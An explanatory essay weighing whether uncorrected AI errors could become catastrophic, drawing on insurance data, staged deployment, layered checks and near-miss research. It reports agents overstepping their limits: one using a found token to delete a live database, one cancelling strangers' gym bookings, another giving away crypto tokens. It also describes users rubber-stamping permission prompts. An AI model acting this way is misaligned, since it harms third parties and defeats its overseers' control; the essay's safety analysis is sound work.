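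Investigators can also start with the worst cases. In the United States, insurers and anaesthetists began collecting confidential malpractice claims to find out what had gone wrong and change how anaesthetists worked. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the death rate fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Deaths and permanent brain damage also fell from 56% of claims to 32%, so the most serious harms shrank faster than the rest. Other improvements in medicine probably contributed, but the trend is the opposite of that in workplace injuries, where deaths fell more slowly.

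### What AI losses have cost so far

The insurance paper by Trout and colleagues, published in July 2026, is one of the few attempts to measure how AI losses are changing. It combines public incident reports, lawsuits and company disclosures into one index and several measures of AI use into another. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year, while use grew about 4.5-fold each year. Over the two years, incidents rose about fourfold and use about 20-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

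That supports the optimists' claim that AI is becoming more reliable in everyday use. But the total number of incidents still quadrupled, and more incidents mean more chances for something to go badly wrong. The index also includes deliberate misuse, not just unintended errors. Trout and colleagues say the data are too noisy and cover too short a period to support strong conclusions.

Trout and colleagues' evidence about severity is a series of examples. In 2022 a chatbot at Air Canada invented a refund policy, which cost the airline less than C$1,000. In 2025 a solar company in Minnesota sued Google, claiming that false statements from its AI search feature had cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Families have filed a growing number of wrongful-death suits over AI systems, and the researchers estimate that each could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars.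 They see the trend as a sign of "thickening tails".

The record loss can grow even if the tail hasn't become heavier, because more incidents mean more chances for an extreme one. If losses followed the Pareto distribution used earlier, with an exponent of 1.16, four times as many incidents would make the typical record about 3.3 times as high. The increase from the Air Canada case to the Minnesota claim is thousands of times larger than that. However, these are examples rather than the largest losses of each year, and a claim in a lawsuit isn't a confirmed loss. Conventional trading software had already cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012.

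A better argument for heavier tails is that people are giving AI systems more important work. An airline chatbot can do only limited damage by misquoting a refund policy, but an agent that moves money or changes software can do much more harm. Trout and colleagues also cite research showing that AI's capabilities are improving faster than its reliability. They conclude that losses could become heavy-tailed if developers and insurers do little to control extreme risks. The lead author works for a company that insures AI, and several others work for insurers, so they have a commercial interest in the market that the paper recommends building, but also a financial reason to estimate the risk correctly.

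Another reason for concern is that many companies depend on the same few AI models. Three providers account for more than 80% of deployments, according to the paper. Suppose that 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million to an AI error in a given year. If the errors are independent, the total loss will be about $10 million in a typical year and hardly ever more than $25 million. But if all the errors come from one shared defect, each year has a 99% chance of no loss and a 1% chance of a $1 billion loss. The average annual loss is the same in both cases, but with the shared defect there is about a 90% chance of no loss in the first ten years.

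Insurers' records can't yet show which case is closer to the truth. More than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is under policies that don't mention AI, so they may record an agent's error as a cyberattack claim or an ordinary professional mistake. Records also become outdated quickly because agents are changing fast. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task agents can complete doubles about every four months. If that rate had held for the past three years, agents could now complete tasks about 500 times as long as they could at the start.

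None of the losses in the paper's examples of AI error approaches the scale of a whole society. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers pool information about incidents and near misses, as the anaesthetists did with claims. That would provide data for precursor analysis, but nuclear analysts also have detailed models of how a reactor can fail. To do the same analysis for AI errors, someone would have to model each kind of system that agents control, including the backups and people that might stop an error from spreading.

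## What skeptics reply

Skeptics lack detailed models of how an AI error could spread, so they have to give more general reasons to think catastrophe is unlikely. The most direct reason is that engineers have already learned to prevent disasters caused by human error.

### Ordinary safety engineering

Shah and colleagues left mistakes out of Google DeepMind's plan for AGI safety mainly because an AI system that makes an honest mistake, like a person who makes one, isn't trying to defeat the safeguards. They say that testing and similar practices have made severe harm from human mistakes "extremely unlikely", and they expect these practices to work about as well for AI. They add that people already defend important systems against deliberate attack. A control system that can withstand hackers should also withstand an agent that accidentally sends it a wrong command.

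Shah and colleagues list four ways to reduce the risk further:

- Make AI systems more capable, because mistakes come from a lack of ability or information.
- Keep AI out of situations with extreme stakes. For example, the leaders of the US and China have affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.
- Use a *shield*, a separate system that checks whether each action is safe before the AI system can take it. Engineers did this with an AI system that cooled data centres.
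- Deploy AI in stages, fixing problems while the stakes are low, as developers of self-driving cars have done.

Software engineers have a well-tested version of the last measure. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on software written by agents, recommends starting with simulations, then running the new version on a copy of live traffic, where it can't affect users. Engineers then release it to a small group and gradually to everyone else, with automated health checks and a tested way to restore the old version.

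The outage of 19 July 2024 shows how much releasing an update in stages can matter. The security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. If the update had gone to 1% of them first, it would have crashed about 85,000, and engineers could have withdrawn it before it reached the rest.

But the outage is also evidence that ordinary safeguards can fail badly. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) cites the outage and Knight Capital's losses to dispute a similar claim in another DeepMind paper, that humans under normal oversight can't cause severe harm. In both cases, a single change got past ordinary controls, and the outage cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone.

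Whether these cases refute the claim depends on what counts as severe. The reviewers count a single incident as severe if it causes a loss of more than $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties. CrowdStrike's outage meets that threshold, but Knight's loss of $460 million doesn't. Shah and colleagues reserve the term for far worse incidents that significantly harm humanity, and they acknowledge that such incidents are so unlikely partly because this threshold is so high.

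The historical record of accidents that significantly harmed humanity is reassuring but short. If we count the 80 years since 1945 as free of them, the reasoning behind the rule of three still can't rule out a risk of up to about 3.7% a year. The true risk may be far lower, but showing that requires knowledge of particular systems and their safeguards.

The four measures also have gaps. Rabanser and colleagues warn that making an agent more capable doesn't automatically make it more reliable. A more capable agent can also still lack information it needs. Shah and colleagues themselves give the example of a hospital where staff pass on important facts by talking, so an AI system that sees only the digital records may make a poor decision. And many defences against attackers keep out unauthorized people, but PocketOS's agent had a valid access token and Knight's program was supposed to be trading.

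Keeping AI out of extreme-stakes situations would work, but someone has to decide not to use it there. Shah and colleagues think such a ban is practical because there are few situations in which a handful of honest mistakes could do severe harm. However, they name two areas where such harm is more plausible. In the military, competition could push countries to use AI despite the risk. In scientific research, an AI system might develop something dangerous without detecting the danger, such as "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones. A shield may not help in such a case, because it can only check for dangers that its designers know how to recognise.

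Shah and colleagues make a good case that honest errors will rarely cause severe harm if people take precautions, including avoiding the most dangerous uses of AI. The researchers may also be right that misuse and misalignment are the greater risks. But predicting that AI errors won't cause a catastrophe also requires a reason to expect that people will take those precautions.

### Earning trust in minor tasks

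In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that organisations will control AI mainly out of self-interest, because poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense". They also argue that an AI system will have to prove itself in less critical work long before anyone trusts it with consequential decisions. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it, so it would never get the chance to make the same kind of mistake with something important.

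Self-driving cars fit this pattern. Developers took more than two decades to get them onto the roads because safety limited how much they could expand each round of testing. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that the cautious Waymo pulled ahead of more aggressive rivals. Cruise lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped Waymo succeed, though a comparison of a few companies can't establish that.

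Narayanan and Kapoor also found that AI adoption is often slow where decisions matter. They collected about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as estimating whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods, and they say safety is a major reason.

These skeptics concede that this optimism could fail if a company is so powerful that its mistakes "might take down civilization with it". Their example is an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes catastrophic data loss. If the company later went out of business, that would be little comfort. They consider such concentrated power a bigger problem than the possible accident, and they recommend decentralisation and resilience. They exclude military AI from their analysis.

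The problem also affects smaller companies, because no company can lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 billion can earn an extra $1 million a year by skipping a safety check, which creates a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of a $100 billion disaster. The expected cost to society is $10 million a year, but the expected cost to the company is only $100,000. Skipping the check makes business sense, even though the expected harm is ten times the company's extra earnings. Companies have more reason to prevent frequent errors, because one that keeps overcharging customers will soon lose them. Self-interest therefore protects least against the rarest and most harmful errors. Narayanan and Kapoor want regulation to fill the gaps that markets leave.

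*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, which expects much faster AI progress. It argues that they looked only at the most conservative users, when the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital might spend months deciding whether to buy a sepsis model, but a doctor can open a chatbot without asking anyone. The group cites studies in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. In another survey, 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week.

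These figures measure how many people use AI, not how much authority they give it. A doctor who asks a chatbot to look for problems in a treatment plan still decides what to do. But the figures do show that people can bring AI into important work without their institution testing it first.

An agent can also gain authority that nobody meant to give it, as PocketOS's agent did when it found an access token. Nobody had decided that it was reliable enough to control a live database, so it skipped the gradual promotion that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

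The effect of reckless adopters depends on how much harm one of them can do. If each of 100 companies has a 5% chance of deploying an agent too soon, the chance that at least one does is 99.4%. That is tolerable if each company can harm only its own customers, but not if any one could bring down a national power grid. The AI Futures Project expects the most important adopters to be AI developers, governments and militaries. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is much more convincing for car makers and hospitals than for these adopters, which may face less regulation, stronger competition or both.

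### More scrutiny where the stakes are higher

A company that is generally careless may still be careful with its most dangerous decisions. Banks examine a million-dollar transfer more closely than a ten-dollar one. If people supervise AI in the same way, more severe errors will tend to be corrected more often, and the average correction rate will make AI look more dangerous than it is.

Some developers try to match their products' safeguards to the stakes. Cursor, whose coding agent deleted PocketOS's database, describes a system that lets agents act freely when the stakes are low and slows them down before they cross an important boundary. A second AI system judges each action in context before it runs, because the same command can be harmless in one project and ruinous in another.

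Anthropic found signs of a similar pattern in how its customers use agents. Claude rated each action's risk and autonomy on a scale of 1 to 10. A low autonomy score meant that the agent seemed to be following explicit human instructions. The table shows the average ratings for some groups of similar actions.

| What the agents were doing | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
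| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Releasing bug fixes for live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Checking that computer systems were working | 1.1 | 8.0 |

In these groups, people mostly gave agents less autonomy when the risk was higher. But Anthropic chose the groups as examples of high risk or high autonomy, so they aren't enough to establish how strong the relationship is overall. One exception, a group of actions that involved hiding code that steals access keys, scored 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy, though many of these actions may have been tests.

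Agents may become more careful when work gets harder. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But people were less involved in complex tasks, and complexity doesn't directly measure the stakes.

The evidence on human attention is less encouraging. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), an article by Unless, a company that sells AI agents, reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. In Anthropic's coding trial, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands they saw early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The later commands were no less dangerous, so the testers had probably got used to clicking "yes".

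People also have to recognise that the stakes are high. *Unless* describes an Australian who asked an agent to book a gym class. The agent found that it could cancel other people's reservations, so it removed the person at the top of the waiting list and moved its user up. It couldn't undo the change when the user asked. A request to approve the booking would have looked harmless because the user wanted the booking.

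The cryptocurrency figure in the table raises the same concern. Claude rated the risk of those trades at only 2.2 on average, where 1 means that a mistake would have no consequences. Some of the trades may have been simulated, but Lobstar Wilde, a cryptocurrency trading agent, gave away tokens worth hundreds of thousands of dollars in a single transfer.

People therefore tend to scrutinise actions more closely when they look dangerous. Suppose that of 100 dangerous errors, 80 look dangerous beforehand and 20 look routine. If people catch 95% of the errors that look dangerous but only 20% of those that look routine, 20 errors will escape, and 16 of them will have looked routine. Catching 99% of the dangerous-looking errors instead of 95% would reduce the total only to about 17. Keeping the 95% rate but learning to recognise half of the routine-looking errors as dangerous would reduce it to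 12 or 13.

The skeptics are probably right about familiar, clearly labeled dangers, such as reactive chemicals or large payments. An agent that is wrong about what it is doing is harder to supervise, because it may also misjudge the stakes. PocketOS's agent apparently thought it was deleting test data, so a rule requiring approval for changes to live data would have helped only if software outside the agent could tell which data was live.

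### Many chances to intervene

Someone who overlooks the danger at first may still notice it later. For an error to become a catastrophe, the agent usually has to take a harmful action, have enough access for the action to matter, get past automated limits and do further damage before anyone responds. People or software have a chance to stop it at each step. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that financial controls, safety regulations and other institutional checks provide "multiple layers of protection" against misalignment. Those layers should also protect against honest errors.

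Even mediocre checks can be very effective in combination. If a dangerous error has to get past ten independent checks, each of which misses half of all errors, its chance of getting through is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%.

This calculation depends heavily on the checks being independent. Suppose there is a 5% chance that something makes all ten fail together, and otherwise they work as before. The chance that the error gets through is then 5% plus 95% of 0.1%, or about 5.1%, roughly 52 times as high as with independent checks.

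| Arrangement of checks | Chance that a dangerous error gets through |
|---|---|
| Ten independent checks that each miss half | 0.1% |
| The same ten, with a 5% chance that all fail together | 5.1% |
| Twenty such checks, with the same 5% chance | 5.0% |
| Ten checks that each miss only a tenth, with the same 5% chance | 5.0% |
| Ten checks that each miss half, with a 1% chance that all fail together | 1.1% |

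Once the checks can fail together, adding more of them or improving each one barely helps. Removing the shared cause of failure helps much more.

As with redundant programs, testing each check separately can hide a shared cause of failure. In the second row of the table, each check misses 52.5% of errors instead of 50%. A tester would need about 1,600 trials of a single check to distinguish those rates reliably. The difference would be much easier to see if the tester ran all ten checks on the same errors and counted how often all ten failed together.

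Shared causes are common in organisations. If the same AI model writes a program, tests it and reviews it, one misunderstanding could get past all three steps. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes another possibility, in which staff rely on AI so much that they gradually let several safeguards weaken. Those safeguards would then all be weak for the same reason when a later error occurred. This scenario is hypothetical, though Knight Capital did have several weak safeguards at once.

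Some errors also have far fewer than ten steps. PocketOS's agent needed only a token and one command to delete the database. The number of errors matters as well. If 1,000 dangerous errors each have about a 0.1% chance of getting through, there is a 62% chance that at least one does. If each has a 5.1% chance, 14 errors are enough to make it more likely than not that at least one gets through.

The 5% is an illustration, and no one has measured the real figure for AI errors. If the chance of a joint failure were 0.01%, an error would have about a 0.11% chance of getting through, and the skeptics' calculation would be nearly right. Organisations can make joint failures less likely by using checks that depend on different evidence, different software and people with different employers. The argument from many steps is strong where they have done this, but elsewhere a long list of safeguards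 may provide much less protection than it seems to.

### Warnings from near misses

Skeptics also argue that an organisation should get some warning before its safeguards fail together. *Near Misses as Signals of System Vulnerability in Thoracic Surgery* reports that serious harm to patients is rarely abrupt and usually follows smaller failures, such as missed signs, delayed decisions and poor communication. *Categorizing errors in high‐reliability organizations* describes near misses as inexpensive early warnings for industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Nuclear regulators use them to estimate the probability of a meltdown. Near misses could be easier to find with AI agents, because their activity logs may contain some that nobody noticed at the time.

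Looking back from a disaster can make the warnings seem clearer than they were. If investigators find a missed sign before 95% of serious complications, it sounds like an excellent warning. But if they would also find one in 90% of operations that went well, it hardly helps a surgeon tell which patient is in danger. (Both percentages are invented.)

Organisations also have to treat a near miss as a warning, but people often treat it as a success. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure, depending on the version of the story. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but gave significantly different ratings after a failure, even though the difference between the near miss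 and the failure was partly due to chance.

In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss chose riskier options than people who didn't. They felt safer, though they didn't necessarily think failure was less likely.

A near miss is only slightly reassuring. Suppose a manager thinks a hazard causes a disaster either 10% or 1% of the time, and considers the two rates equally likely. The average risk is 5.5%. If the hazard then arises once without causing a disaster, the manager should lower that estimate only to about 5.3%. If the manager hadn't known that the hazard could arise at all, the near miss should raise their estimate of the overall danger.

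How people see a near miss affects the risks they take afterward. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied decisions about hurricanes, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen underestimated the danger and took more risks, while seeing it as a disaster that almost happened encouraged precautions. This held across levels of expertise.

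An automated check at Anthropic stopped an agent's commands from destroying training jobs. Someone could conclude from this near miss that the check works, which is true, or that only one check stood between the agent and a serious loss. The second interpretation would give engineers more reason to add a different kind of safeguard.

Airlines show both the promise and the limits of learning from near misses. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) examined US airlines' records from 1990 to 2007. By the time of the study, these airlines had reduced the risk of death to 0.003 per 100 million passengers. They improved after accidents, including those of other airlines, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without clear signs of serious danger.

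In The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016), Madsen said that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry. Other organisations may do much worse. The nurses in *Understanding nurses’ experiences with near‐miss error reporting omissions in large hospitals* regarded near misses as a normal part of the job and didn't report them. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article for workplace safety professionals, concludes from the research that people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming.

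Organisations can overlook even a full failure. Railway closed the gap in its API only after PocketOS's loss, even though another customer had already suffered a loss, which should have been easier to recognise than a near miss.

Near misses can therefore prevent disasters if an organisation records them and asks what would have happened with worse luck. The airline results suggest that this works best for dangers people can already see. It is less likely to help with an AI error whose effects look normal, because nobody will record it as a near miss.

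### Whether the argument condemns every technology

All technologies have errors that escape correction, and the worst of them may be unlike the rest. If the selection argument is a reason to fear AI, it seems to be a reason to fear electricity, aircraft and vaccines as well, yet people made those safe enough to use. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) argues that society made other hazardous technologies safe mainly by governing the people and institutions that build and use them, and that the same will be true of AI.

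The argument's conclusion is only that a high average correction rate is weak evidence about the worst errors. The charge would succeed if the conclusion were that any technology with uncorrected errors is too dangerous to use. The weaker conclusion is true of aircraft too. Even if an airliner's crew corrects 99% of faults, aviation regulators want evidence about how the aircraft could crash and what would prevent it before they approve it.

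For many technologies, we can rule out a catastrophe without knowing much about the rarest faults, because no fault could do enough damage. The worst a toaster is likely to do is burn down a house. Nuclear reactors can do far more damage, so regulators do worry about their rarest accidents. The amount of evidence needed therefore depends on the technology and, for AI, on how it is used. A program that suggests film titles needs much less evidence because, like a toaster, it can do only limited harm.

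AI differs from most technologies in several ways, though each has precedents. One general-purpose model can do thousands of jobs, so a single defect can affect many industries. The same is true of an operating system, as CrowdStrike's outage showed. Developers also replace models quickly, which leaves less time to build a safety record, but software companies have long released frequent updates.

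A worry more specific to AI is that people use it to check work as well as do it. According to *The Competence Shadow* (2026), some vendors promise that using AI in the analysis will cut the effort of certifying a product's safety by 60 to 80%. The paper raises the possibility that this could leave gaps nobody sees until an accident. A convincing safety analysis from an AI system might discourage an engineer from looking further, whereas a faulty aircraft part doesn't make its inspector less competent.

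Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, extend this worry to whole institutions. They argue that the most consequential failure may be that society gradually loses its ability to notice and correct errors, rather than any single terrible output. People come to trust an AI system that is usually right, so they check it less, and they may not discover that they trust it too much until it makes a serious mistake. Reviewers may still sign off on decisions but no longer have the time, knowledge or authority to challenge them.

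If reviewers become complacent, a more accurate system could leave more errors uncorrected. Suppose an office makes 1,000 errors a year and its reviewers catch 90% of them, leaving 100. It adopts an AI system that halves the errors to 500, but the reviewers become complacent and catch only 70%, leaving 150. The office is better off only if its reviewers still catch more than 80%.

Kasneci and Kasneci call their paper a perspective piece and don't estimate how often this happens. Some of the research they cite on excessive trust in automation predates modern language models, so the problem isn't unique to AI. There is also evidence in the other direction, since AI helped radiologists find more cancers and Anthropic's automated check caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did. AI could improve correction in some institutions and weaken it in others.

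The objection that the argument proves too much therefore fails against its modest conclusion, but it is a fair reply to anyone who treats that conclusion as a forecast of disaster. Showing that AI deserves more concern than other technologies would require evidence that it weakens error correction in practice. To get such evidence, Kasneci and Kasneci suggest planting known errors in the work that people review and recording how many they catch. An organisation could do this before it adopts AI and repeat it every few months. If reviewers kept catching as many errors as before, the worry about lost skill would look much weaker at that organisation.
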